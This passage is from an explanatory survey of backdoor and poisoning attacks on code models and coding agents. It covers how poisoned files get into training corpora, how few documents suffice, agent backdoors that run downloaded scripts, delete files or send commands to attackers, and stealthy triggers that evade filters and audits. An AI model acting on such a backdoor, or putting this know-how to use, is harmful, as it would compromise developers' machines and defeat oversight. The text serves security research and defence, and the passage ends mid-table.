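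A popularity filter based on stars alone is therefore weak. In The Stack v2, stars could even help an attacker's modified copy outrank the original during deduplication. *OpenClassGen* (2025), a research collection of Python classes, used stricter checks. Each project had to have at least one release and two contributors, and the selection dropped the lowest quarter of projects by pull requests, by issues and by lines of code. A determined attacker could fake all of these, but it would take more work than buying stars. Developers could also run a tool like StarScout on the repositories they plan to use.

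### Poisoning datasets through the web

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that outsiders can get chosen content into widely used datasets. Their first attack exploits image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses and captions, from which each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, and whoever buys one controls what later users download from it, even though the list stays the same. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M. They bought some of the domains and, without serving any poisoned content, counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

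The second attack targets Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its articles on a schedule. The process copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can make a malicious edit just before it copies a page. Moderators may revert the edit within minutes, but the edit remains in the published copy.

The first attack wouldn't work on The Stack v2 in the same way. BigCode released Software Heritage identifiers, which depend on a file's content, so nobody can substitute a different file under the same identifier. A training set distributed as a list of repository addresses would lack that protection. The Wikipedia attack has a closer parallel in code, where an attacker could make a malicious change to a popular project that the maintainers soon undo. That change would enter The Stack v2 only if it was in the main branch when Software Heritage made its last copy.

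Neither attack accounts for data cleaning. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely comments posted on other people's websites are to reach a training corpus, including whether they survive cleaning. They made offline copies of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, replaced existing comments with their own text, and ran the copies through the tools used for Dolma 3, an open training corpus.

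1. They found comments on 3.4% of pages.
2. The inserted text survived extraction from the web page in 71.9% of cases.
3. Of those pages, 5.5% passed the filters for form, language and quality.

The three figures multiply to about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the corpus would have to attempt roughly 190,000. The true success rate may be lower, since the researchers posted nothing on live sites and could not see every defence against spam.

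Someone who owns a repository skips the first two steps. If the archive copies the repository and the files don't duplicate others, about 250 of 267 files would pass filtering at the rate Zhang and colleagues measured for defective code. Based on these numbers, code corpora look much easier to enter than general web corpora, mainly because repository owners control the entire file.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on poisoned text that favoured one company over another. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, 0.1% poison raised the preference for that company by 19.0 percentage points after pretraining but only 2.6 points after instruction tuning. Their smallest model kept more of the effect. This suggests that later training can weaken the effect of pretraining poison, but it doesn't always. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026)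 planted a backdoor that survived when the model was later trained on clean data to act as an agent.

### How many poisoned documents are enough?

Researchers studying pretraining poisoning had usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text in a large corpus. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned data or the number of poisoned documents.

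The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training data was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models saw far more clean text than the smallest. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. A poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

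The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They considered a rise of 50 enough for noticeable damage. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while the attack did not work with 100. Poisoning the largest models took no more documents than poisoning the smallest, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data.

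The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, an average of 1,680 each. For StarCoder2's largest training set, which has 913 billion unique tokens, the poison rate would be

420,000 / 913,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00000046, or 0.000046%.

That is one token in about 2.2 million. The table shows how far apart the two assumptions are as the corpus grows.

| Training set | Tokens | Poison rate with 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% rate |
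|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues' 13B models | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| StarCoder2, largest model | 913 billion | 0.000046% | 544,000 |
| The Stack v3, training set | 4.9 trillion | 0.0000086% | 2.9 million |

One person could plausibly publish 250 files, but publishing 2.9 million unnoticed would be much harder. However, the last two rows apply the count of 250 to larger sets than Souly and colleagues tested, and to a different kind of data.

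A backdoor that produces vulnerable code may also need more than 250 documents. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, without further training for a particular task. Any nonsense counts as success, whatever text came before it. A model with a useful code backdoor has to write a working program that fits the programmer's file but gets one detail wrong. Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data for two other payloads, switching from English to German and complying with harmful requests. Both are more specific than gibberish, but they are still broad, easily recognised changes in behaviour.

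The trigger could make an even bigger difference. The gibberish trigger was a phrase that clean documents had no reason to contain, so extra clean data didn't contradict the poison. Code triggers often appear in clean files, followed by safe code. The `requests` import, for example, barely worked as a trigger for CodeBreaker. If it were as common in The Stack v2's 56 million Python training files as in CodeBreaker's training data, around 490,000 normal uses would compete with the attacker's 250. It seems more plausible that a fixed number of poisoned files would be enough for a rare trigger, such as one project's module name.

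Some evidence from code favors the attacker, since extra clean data barely weakened TrojanPuzzle. But Aghakhani and colleagues tested no more than 240,000 files, and The Stack v2 has more than 200 times as many Python training files. None of these researchers has pretrained a code model on a corpus of that size containing a few hundred files of subtly vulnerable code.

### Closed pipelines and known cases

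Outsiders know much less about the models most programmers use. Lozhkov and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google disclosed little about how they developed GPT-4 and Gemini, and that even some companies that released their models' weights, including the makers of Code Llama and DeepSeek-Coder, did not release the training data. Zhang and colleagues add that commercial crawlers don't publish what they fetch or store. A closed laboratory might scan its code for vulnerabilities, give more weight to trusted projects or exclude new accounts. It might also do none of this and collect more than BigCode did. Outsiders can't tell which from the pass rates of open pipelines.

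None of these studies reports a confirmed case of a code model acquiring a backdoor from poisoned public code. Carlini and colleagues looked for real uses of their expired-domain attack in two image datasets and found none. The closest case for code is Poison Fountain, which had ten code files archived by Common Crawl by June 2026. All ten passed the reproduced StarCoder2 filters, but those filters apply to repository files, and these files did not come from repositories. Zhang and colleagues also did not train a model on them.

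Planted vulnerabilities in repositories would be harder to find than the altered images that Carlini and colleagues searched for. They could check whether an image had changed after its domain changed hands, but an insecure call that someone planted looks the same as one a programmer wrote by mistake.

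## Backdoored coding agents that run commands

A backdoored coding agent can do harm immediately, whereas a vulnerable code suggestion does none until the program ships. The model writes a command, a program called a harness runs it on the developer's machine, and the model reads the result before writing the next one. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses. If the developer lets the harness run commands without asking, a malicious command takes effect before anyone can reject it.

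In exchange, the attack is harder to hide. ECB mode looks like an ordinary mistake, but a command that fetches a script from an unknown server looks like an attack to anyone who reads the log. The attack is easier to design, though, because a malicious command can be the same every time, whereas a useful vulnerability has to fit the program around it. It is also easier to trigger, because agents open files and search directories by themselves, so a trigger can reach the model through a file name that the user never typed.

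### Planting a command during pretraining

Hu and colleagues tested whether an outsider could plant a malicious command in a model's pretraining data, long before the model becomes an agent. They trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. Poisoned text made up 0.1% of the tokens. The planted command downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can change the script later without modifying the model.

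Each model then went through clean versions of the stages that turn a base model into an agent:

1. Supervised fine-tuning used about 144,000 examples of shell commands, general instructions and safe answers.
2. Preference training used about 9,400 pairs of answers and taught the model to favour the safer one in each pair.
3. Reinforcement learning used 200 shell tasks with answers that a program could check.

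The researchers tried two triggers. One was any file path containing the name of the AI company Anthropic. Such paths could appear naturally on that company's machines, so an attacker could target the company without any access to it. The other was a rare string of punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it.

They also compared two ways of writing the poison. Some documents showed the behaviour in made-up conversations where the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Others stated it as a fact; for example, a commit message might mention in passing that a certain path now calls for the command. Language models wrote both kinds, on thousands of topics, so that the rule appeared in many contexts.

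Documents that stated the rule worked far better than the conversations. After all the clean training, 4-billion-parameter models that had been trained on the conversations produced the payload at least once in 32 tries on 3.2% of prompts with the path trigger and on none with the rare string. The table gives the results for documents that stated the rule, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Path, attack@32 | Path, single try | Rare string, attack@32 | Rare string, single try |
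|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a habit of responding from the conversations, which clean conversations can overwrite, but learns a belief from the stated rule, which later training never corrects. They did not test this explanation directly. The stated rule was also written in 50 styles and the conversations in only 20, which may account for some of the gap. Either way, a developer who filters out text that looks like agent transcripts would remove only the weaker of the two poisons.

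The backdoor persisted through clean training. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the path trigger, attack@32 was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. It averaged only 30.2% straight after pretraining because the base model could not yet follow the conversation format, so the fine-tuning that turned the model into a useful agent also made the backdoor work more often. *Sleeper Agents* reported similar persistence, but here the attacker supplied only documents.

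However, the later stages were small by commercial standards, and the pipeline had no mid-training stage. Hu and colleagues say it is unknown whether poison would persist through one. They also added the poison to an already cleaned corpus, so the experiment does not show how many of the poisoned documents filtering would have removed.

### How much the trigger matters

The large gap between the two triggers is partly due to the test prompts. For the path trigger, the researchers used requests to set up software, and at least one told the agent to use a remote setup script. Downloading and running a script is a natural response to such a request. For the rare string, they used unrelated shell tasks and deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of an ordinary path from the effect of a request that already invites a download.

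The checks for false activation also left out setup requests with another company's name in the path, so they don't show whether the model was responding to the name or partly to the kind of request. In the checks that were run, the poisoned models never produced the payload on a standard set of 300 shell tasks, and produced it in at most 0.06% of tries on the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed. The models trained without poison never produced the payload on any prompt, so the poison certainly caused the behaviour.

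Hu and colleagues emphasise attack@32 because an agent may meet the trigger over many turns and many users, and the attacker needs only one success. This emphasis is reasonable for the path trigger, but with the rare string, repeated tries help less than the averages suggest. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance of setting off the backdoor, attack@32 would be about 44%, but the measured value was 10.5%. A few prompts therefore set off the backdoor fairly often, and most never did.

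The models in this test were also very simple agents. They wrote one answer per task, and the researchers searched the answer for the command without running it. A second model judged that over 93% of the commands would have worked as written. On clean shell tasks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models exactly matched the reference command 11.5% of the time, against 11.9% for the unpoisoned one. The poison didn't noticeably reduce ability, though ability was already low without it.

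### Model size and the number of documents

Average success rose with model size for both triggers. Hu and colleagues think larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training, and expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. By contrast, Anthropic reported that size made almost no difference to Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. The two results may be compatible, because gibberish was easy enough for even the smallest models to learn, which left larger models little room to do better.

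The rise with model size is less steady than the averages suggest. With the path trigger, the three 1.7-billion-parameter runs ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, although the three 4-billion-parameter runs were all higher. In a side experiment with 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, attack@32 was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The larger models had larger corpora in that experiment, and each figure comes from a single run. The middle model's rate was also higher with 50,000 documents than in any of its three main runs, which used ten times as many, so chance differences between runs are evidently large.

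The same caution applies to the smallest doses. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the tokens, the largest model produced the payload within 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts containing the rare-string trigger. Its single-try rate was 0.07%. The 1.4% rate is higher than the 0.8% for 50,000 documents, which the researchers attributed to noise. But the model never produced the payload on the same tasks without the trigger, so a trace of the backdoor probably survived.

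With 250 documents, the number that was enough for Souly and colleagues, none of the five models tested produced the payload after the clean training. The comparison is a little unfair because these documents were much shorter, at around 200 tokens each, so it takes roughly 2,500 of them to match the total length of Souly and colleagues' 250. Even allowing for length, a command that survives agent training seems much harder to plant than gibberish.

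Planting a vulnerability may be harder still. Hu and colleagues tested only a fixed command, and they say it remains open whether pretraining poison can make an agent insert subtle vulnerabilities fitted to each codebase it edits. The security firm AISLE has tried part of this by fine-tuning. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher trained five open models to add a payload only when they edited Linux kernel files. All of their kernel edits contained the payload, and the models behaved normally on every other task tested. A whole codebase can therefore serve as a trigger, at least for an attacker who controls the training, but fitting a different, plausible flaw to each codebase is a harder problem.

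### Poisoning a model that is already an agent

An attacker can also start from a finished model, plant the backdoor by fine-tuning and publish the result as an improved version. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned backdoors into Qwen3.5 models of 4 and 9 billion parameters, but didn't release the modified models. The trigger was a fixed keyword in a file's name or contents. The payloads deleted the project's files, sent the user's later commands to the attacker, or opened remote access to the machine.

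Their training set contained about 2,400 clean recordings of solved coding tasks, plus 600 or 1,200 poisoned ones, which they call poison rates of 25% and 50% relative to the clean recordings. Each poisoned recording also had a clean twin without the trigger, which taught the model to behave normally when the trigger was absent, as the good examples did for Schuster and colleagues. Counting the twins, the poisoned recordings made up a sixth or a quarter of the set. These rates can't be compared with the 0.1% used by Hu and colleagues, which amounted to 100 million tokens of documents.

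On held-out tasks similar to the training data, the attack succeeded in 86% to 100% of cases at both rates. The researchers then placed the keyword in five public GitHub repositories and gave the agent harmless jobs, such as summarising the project. The table shows how often the payload ran and had its intended effect in these tests.

| Payload | 4 billion, 25% | 4 billion, 50% | 9 billion, 25% | 9 billion, 50% |
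|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the project's files | 63.4% | 84.4% | 49.2% | 94.0% |
| Sends commands to the attacker | 32.7% | 94.8% | 58.4% | 84.1% |
| Opens remote access | 44.3% | 89.7% | 57.9% | 89.0% |

Attack success on familiar tasks is therefore a poor predictor of success elsewhere. The researchers tested poison rates of 10% and below with one of the payloads, and at those rates the attack never worked in the new repositories. The averages at 25% also combine very different results. The smaller model ran the payloads in at least 90% of trials in one repository and never in another. Unlike in the pretraining experiment, the attack didn't consistently work better on larger models.

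These rates count only the trials in which the agent came across the trigger. In one repository that happened in as few as 11 of 20 trials, so an attacker's overall success rate would be lower. False activation occurred in only one combination, where the 9-billion-parameter model ran the remote-access payload without the trigger in a quarter of the trials in one repository.

### The model's reasoning gives the attack away

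Both models write out their reasoning before they act, and in the poisoned recordings this reasoning acknowledged the trigger and the payload. When Syros and colleagues left out those remarks, the attack's success rate in the new repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger. The larger model still ran the payload on 60.9% of familiar tasks, so it had learned something from the recordings that did not carry over to the new repositories.

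Someone who read the agent's reasoning would therefore have a good chance of noticing this backdoor. The final reply alone might not reveal it, since the model can run the payload alongside the requested work and report only that work. Reading the reasoning may not always work, though. Syros and colleagues cite other research in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked harmless, and suggest that attackers could combine the two methods.

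### Repairing the damage with reinforcement learning

The poisoned fine-tuning made the models worse at ordinary programming, so the researchers added a short round of reinforcement learning on 100 to 200 clean coding tasks. They measured the models' ability on TerminalBench-Lite, which covers terminal work, and SWE-bench Verified, which covers real GitHub issues. The attack success rates are for the payload that sends commands to the attacker.

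| Model and stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, original | 31.0% | 42.9% | – |
| After poisoned fine-tuning | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9 billion, original | 40.9% | 54.3% | – |
| After poisoned fine-tuning | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

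Reinforcement learning repaired the smaller model well but left its backdoor intact. Syros and colleagues conclude that it recovers most or all of the loss, but for the larger model this is true only if we exclude tasks that ran out of time. The time limit would matter to a user waiting for an agent to finish, and reinforcement learning recovered almost nothing when all tasks were counted.

The smaller poisoned model scored higher than the original on TerminalBench-Lite, but it had extra training that the original did not get. A clean model with the same training might have improved as much or more. Still, a user comparing published scores would see only that the poisoned model beat the original on one test and nearly matched it on the other.

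### Working across harnesses, or in only one

The researchers made the poisoned recordings in Claude Code, then tried the models in two harnesses that they had not used in training. The smaller model's success rate was 97.0% in Claude Code, 74.0% in the open-source harness Pi and 37.3% in Codex. The larger model's rates were 91.0%, 77.0% and 63.0%. The drop was probably bigger in Codex because it takes shell commands in a different form from the one in the training recordings. An attacker who publishes a model therefore doesn't need to know which harness the victim will use.

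The attacker can also restrict the backdoor to one harness. Harnesses give the model a list of available tools, and Syros and colleagues made the payload depend on both the keyword and a tool that only Claude Code offers. When both were present, the attack succeeded in 62.8% of trials for the smaller model and 95.0% for the larger. It never succeeded without the tool or in Pi. An auditor who tested either model in a different harness would miss the backdoor even with the right keyword, much as an auditor with the wrong hardware could miss FloatDoor.

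Attackers may publish the poisoned recordings instead of the model. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on Kerkoporta, cover both poisoned datasets and poisoned models in *Trained to betray*. A company that fine-tunes its own agent on a poisoned dataset plants the backdoor itself. The Kerkoporta results suggest that this route is harder for the attacker, because the company may mix in enough clean data to bring the poison rate below the level that worked in new repositories. The company might also remove the recorded reasoning, which the attack depended on.

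### A backdoor for under $100

Other demonstrations have used much less data. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a researcher poisoned an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, in about an hour for under $100. *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (TechNews, 2026) identifies her as Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and an advocate for the security company Semgrep. According to *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (ThreatCluster, 2026), she needed only ten malicious training examples to make the model run remote code.

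The price is plausible, since Syros and colleagues fine-tuned on a single data-centre graphics card. Ten examples is surprisingly few compared with their 600. The most likely reason is that a demonstration only has to work on the prompts chosen for it, whereas Kerkoporta had to work over many steps in unfamiliar repositories. The cheap attack is good evidence that almost anyone can plant some kind of backdoor, but weaker evidence that it would work reliably in a stranger's project.

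An attacker may not need training examples to plant a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes backdooring a capable agent model by editing fewer than ten neurons. The technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Microsoft also found that frontier agents could spot the unusual edits in the weights.

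Such attacks could reach more or fewer people depending on where those people get their models. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a reply to an essay on the risks of open models, points out that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new hash (a short code computed from the file's contents), so users who check that they have the official release are unaffected. This check works well against someone secretly swapping one model for another, but it doesn't help against poisoned pretraining data, because the official release would contain the backdoor.

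Many people who want a modified model download an "abliterated" version, which someone has edited so that it no longer refuses requests. ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* calls abliteration the most popular reason for downloading modified weights without checking them. The security firm built a backdoored model with 7 billion parameters and ran it in Codex, where it leaked a project's credentials as soon as a trigger phrase appeared.

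Real attackers have already targeted the same users with a simpler method. On 27 November 2026, malspark published a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious "uncensored" models with 2,428 downloads in total. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), three of the five instruct coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user types "What is". Those three accounted for 482 of the downloads.

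The attackers put this behaviour in the chat template, a small script that comes with the model and formats every prompt, rather than training it into the weights. The attack is closer to INSEC's hidden comment than to a backdoor in the weights, and replacing the template would remove it. But for a user who downloads the file and gives the model access to a shell, the result is much the same as if the weights were backdoored.

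## Triggers that leave a program's behaviour unchanged

Some code models mainly analyse code, for example to summarise a function, suggest a name for it or check it for defects. Attacks on these models differ from attacks on autocompleters because the attacker often writes the model's input. For instance, someone who contributes a malicious function to a project may want a model to describe it as harmless, and can put the trigger in the function itself.

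The trigger must not break the program. According to *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, a parser may reject poisoned code that doesn't compile, and tests or reviewers may catch code that behaves differently. An attacker who hides a trigger in a malicious function presumably also wants that function to keep working. The trigger should also be rare in ordinary code.

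### Dead code and new names

This Python function has five lines:

```python
def average(prices):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        total += price
    return total / len(prices)
```

One kind of trigger is dead code, a statement that never runs. An attacker could add `if random() < 0: print("fail")` as the first line of the body. Python's `random()` never returns a negative number, so the message never prints and the average stays the same. (The file does have to import `random`, or the new line will crash the program.)

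The other main kind of trigger consists of new names for variables:

```python
def average(prices):
    data = 0
    for train in prices:
        data += train
    return data / len(prices)
```

Python computes the same average whatever the local variables are called. But names are often the best clue to a function's purpose, so a model that reads code uses them. This version keeps the name `prices` because other parts of the program may use it when they call the function.

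### Dead code in a model that names methods

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, attacked models that predict a method's name from its body. In one version of the attack, every poisoned function contained the line of dead code quoted above. In the other, a small grammar generated a new line for each function by combining an `if` or a `while`, a mathematical function, an impossible comparison and a random message.

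Compilers routinely delete code that can't run, but Clang, a widely used compiler, leaves such lines in place because it can't determine that sin(*x*) < −2 is always false, even at its highest optimisation level. JBMC, a tool for verifying Java programs, also failed to prove this.

The researchers used a seq2seq model, which processes code as a sequence of tokens, and a code2seq model, which processes paths through the code's syntax tree. In the easier test, the model had to output "create entry" whenever the trigger was present. In the harder one, it had to add "new" before the name it would otherwise have output. The table shows the attack success rates.

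| Model and language | "create entry", same line, 1% poison | "create entry", generated lines, 1% poison | "new" added, same line, 10% poison | "new" added, generated lines, 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq, Java | 99.9% | 97.2% | 69.8% | 67.9% |
| seq2seq, Python | 97.8% | 96.9% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| code2seq, Java | 93.6% | 94.6% | 65.8% | 59.0% |

Generating a different line of dead code for each function barely weakened the attack, presumably because the models learned to recognise the code's general structure. A text search for one suspicious line would therefore miss most of the poisoned examples.

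The low Python figures in the harder test may understate what the model learned, because an attack counted as a success only if the rest of the name was also right. Doubling the poison rate from 5% to 10% made no difference. Yet a spectral-signature filter, which looks for training examples with unusual internal representations, found at least 99.8% of the poisoned Python functions in this test. The model could evidently recognise the trigger, even though it rarely produced the whole name.

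The filter also worked well against the easier attack on seq2seq at a 5% poison rate, finding nearly all the poison, and the backdoor disappeared after retraining. But at 1%, it found at most 3.9% of the Java functions with generated lines, and the retrained model still gave the attacker's answer about 98% of the time.

### Names chosen to suit each program

Dead code is also easy for a person to spot. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, introduced AFRAIDOOR, which renames variables instead and chooses different names for each function. It works as follows:

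1. The attacker trains a small, simple model on clean data, since the victim's model may be unknown.
2. In each function to be poisoned, the attacker replaces the local names with placeholders and calculates which words would push the small model towards the desired answer.
3. Each variable gets the word that pushes hardest, unless Python reserves that word or the function already uses it.
4. The attacker attaches the desired answer to the renamed function and adds it to the training data.

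The calculation in step 2 uses gradients, which estimate how a small change in the input would change the model's loss, here its error relative to the attacker's answer. Suppose a variable occurs at positions *L*, and *g*<sub>i</sub>(*w*) is the gradient for word *w* at position *i*. The new name is the word that minimises

(1/|*L*|) × Σ<sub>i∈L</sub> *g*<sub>i</sub>(*w*).

To set off the backdoor later, the attacker runs the same procedure on the malicious function.

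Yang and colleagues tested the attack on three pretrained code models, CodeBERT, PLBART and CodeT5, which they fine-tuned on 300,000 Python functions after poisoning 5% of them. They aimed to make the models summarise any function containing the trigger as loading training data "from the disk safely", or name it "load data". In the tests with a filter, they removed suspicious functions from the training data, retrained the model and blocked suspicious inputs. The table gives average success rates across the three models.

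| Trigger | Summaries, no filter | Summaries, filter | Method names, no filter | Method names, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFRAIDOOR's names | 96% | 93% | 98% | 77% |
| Same dead line | 100% | 8% | 100% | 13% |
| Generated dead lines | 100% | 10% | 100% | 14% |

The filter caught about 95% of the dead code in the summarisation data but only 1.4% of the renamed functions. Renaming makes smaller changes than adding a statement, and the changes differ from one function to the next, so the poisoned examples don't form an obvious group.

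AFRAIDOOR's advantage is probably smaller at poison rates that an outsider could achieve. A 5% rate meant poisoning 15,000 functions. When the researchers lowered the rate to 0.5%, the filter caught none of the generated lines of dead code in either task, though it still caught 89% of the identical lines in the summarisation data and 46% in the naming data. An attacker with few poisoned functions may therefore be able to evade this filter with generated dead code, without choosing names.

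AFRAIDOOR also has an obvious weakness that the filter doesn't check for. All 15,000 poisoned functions in the summarisation data had the same summary, so a developer could find them by looking for repeated summaries. Three software engineers who searched samples of the data by hand found only 4% of AFRAIDOOR's functions, compared with 89% of those with generated dead lines and all of those that shared a single dead line. They presumably concentrated on the code rather than the summaries. Two of them described finding one suspicious line and then searching for it elsewhere, which doesn't work when every function has different names.

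Short functions are harder to attack because they contain fewer names to change. Functions on which AFRAIDOOR failed averaged 50 tokens, compared with 77 for those on which it succeeded. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) also criticises AFRAIDOOR for choosing each name independently, which can miss better combinations, and for using names that lose their effect on code from a different dataset.

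### Choosing which functions to poison

An attacker can also attract less attention by poisoning fewer functions. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, from October 2026, describes a way to pick the functions from which a model best learns the trigger. Its triggers come from Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's work and from CodePoisoner, an earlier attack with several kinds of behaviour-preserving trigger that were tested on models that classify or generate code.

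The attacker briefly trains a scoring model on data that includes some candidate poison. For each candidate, the attacker then compares the model's support for the desired answer *y* with the trigger present and with the trigger masked or replaced by something harmless:

score = |log *p*(*y* | trigger) − log *p*(*y* | trigger neutralised)|.

A high score means that the trigger itself is changing the model's answer. The attacker discards the lowest-scoring functions, draws new ones and repeats the process, ten times in the tests on defect detection. In those tests, the attack succeeded when CodeBERT classified a defective C or C++ function as free of defects. The table shows how often this happened at a poison rate of 0.1%, or 21 of 21,854 functions.

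| Trigger | Unpoisoned model | Random functions | Selected functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dead line | 56.7% | 60.6% | 70.7% |
| Generated dead lines | 55.8% | 58.3% | 73.9% |
| Check that always passes | 50.8% | 57.4% | 61.1% |
| Renamed function | 63.4% | 89.2% | 92.8% |
| Number rewritten as a sum | 58.1% | 53.8% | 61.3% |

The unpoisoned model already misses more than half of the defects, so a success rate of 61% indicates only a weak backdoor. Selection helped most with dead code. For the check that always passes and the rewritten number, the gains are about as large as the variation between runs. Selection was hardly needed for the renamed function, since 21 randomly chosen examples were enough to reach 89%. A fixed, unusual name is evidently easy to learn, but it lacks the variety that protects AFRAIDOOR from a text search.

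Selection had a clearer effect on a model that repairs Java code. The attacker wanted it to output a patch containing an infinite loop, which an unpoisoned model would almost never write. With 93 poisoned examples (0.2%), the attack succeeded in 48% to 73% of cases, depending on the trigger, when the examples were selected at random, and in 61% to 88% when they were selected by score.

The attacker needs some of the victim's training data to calculate the scores, but not necessarily all of it. For defect detection, a scoring model trained on a quarter of the data still beat random selection. The paper does not test the attack against defences, so it is unknown whether the selected functions are individually easier to detect than random ones.

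### Triggers that nobody planted

In June 2026, Chen, Sun and colleagues reported in *Securing Code Understanding* that they had found triggers in models that nobody had deliberately poisoned. They used EliBadCode, a tool designed to recover the triggers of planted backdoors. It searches for a variable or method name that pushes the model towards a chosen wrong answer on many different inputs.

The search found names that had some effect for all 44 combinations of model, task and wrong answer. Defect detectors were the most vulnerable. The right name made UniXcoder change its prediction from defective to sound in 74% of cases, CodeBERT in 57% and CodeT5 in 10%. The effect on summaries was weaker. Names that replaced a key word in the summary with its opposite, such as "open" for "close", worked 3% to 8% of the time on StarCoder and 4% to 10% on DeepSeek-Coder. In one case, changing `id` to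 `jupyter_eid` made StarCoder describe a function that closes an item as one that opens a project.

Chen and colleagues attribute these triggers to uneven training data. In the summarisation and code-search data, every trigger they examined contained at least one word that occurred unusually often with the target answer. Removing that word weakened the trigger much more than removing other words did. Changing the training settings when retraining CodeBERT as a defect detector made little difference. But the retrained versions all started from the same pretrained model, so some of the bias could have come from pretraining.

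They call these triggers natural backdoors. In their view, the triggers differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to fool a model, because the triggers reflect patterns in real data. That distinction is rather weak, since the search also optimises the names and some of the results look nothing like ordinary code. One trigger for CodeBERT was `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice`, although the word "Choice" never occurs in the defect-detection dataset.

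Finding a trigger in a model doesn't prove that an attacker put it there. A very high success rate is some evidence that an attacker did, since CodePoisoner's trigger worked nearly 100% of the time on the three defect detectors. But the dead-code backdoors planted with 21 selected functions succeeded 71% to 74% of the time, about as often as UniXcoder's natural trigger. In CodeBERT's last layer, a planted trigger shifted the model's internal values by 7.8 on average and a natural one by 2.8, but that comparison used a strong planted backdoor, and the difference may be smaller for weaker ones.

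Finding the same trigger in several models doesn't show whether it was planted either. Models trained on the same poisoned data would share a planted trigger, and Chen and colleagues found that natural triggers also carry over between models trained on the same data. The training examples are better evidence. The planted backdoors described above all depend on functions with false labels, summaries or repairs, whereas a natural trigger can arise from correct examples if a word happens to appear too often with one answer.

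An attacker can use a natural trigger without any access to the training data. Chen and colleagues trained a small model to imitate GPT-3.5's summaries, searched that model for triggers and tried them on GPT-3.5. One worked 12% of the time and two others failed. A developer therefore has reason to remove a strong trigger even without knowing where it came from.

### AKRASIA puts the trigger's meaning in the prompt

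A model can also learn a trigger from its prompt. *AKRASIA* (Chua, Nambiar and colleagues, September 2026) calls its attack on reasoning models a backdoor, although the attack leaves the model's weights unchanged. The attacker adds two examples to the user's prompt, one with the trigger and the attacker's answer, and one with no trigger and a normal answer. The attacker also adds instructions that tell the model what to do when it sees the trigger and, in the stealthier versions, not to mention it. The trigger, which the attacker inserts into the user's question, can be a comment or a piece of dead code.

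AKRASIA is a prompt attack, like INSEC. The attacker has to intercept the prompt or run a service that offers to improve it. The table shows success rates for three tasks: writing programs with a harmful addition, wrongly predicting a program's output, and wrongly answering multiple-choice questions about code.

| Model | Writing programs | Predicting output | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.7% | 84.4% | 92.0% |
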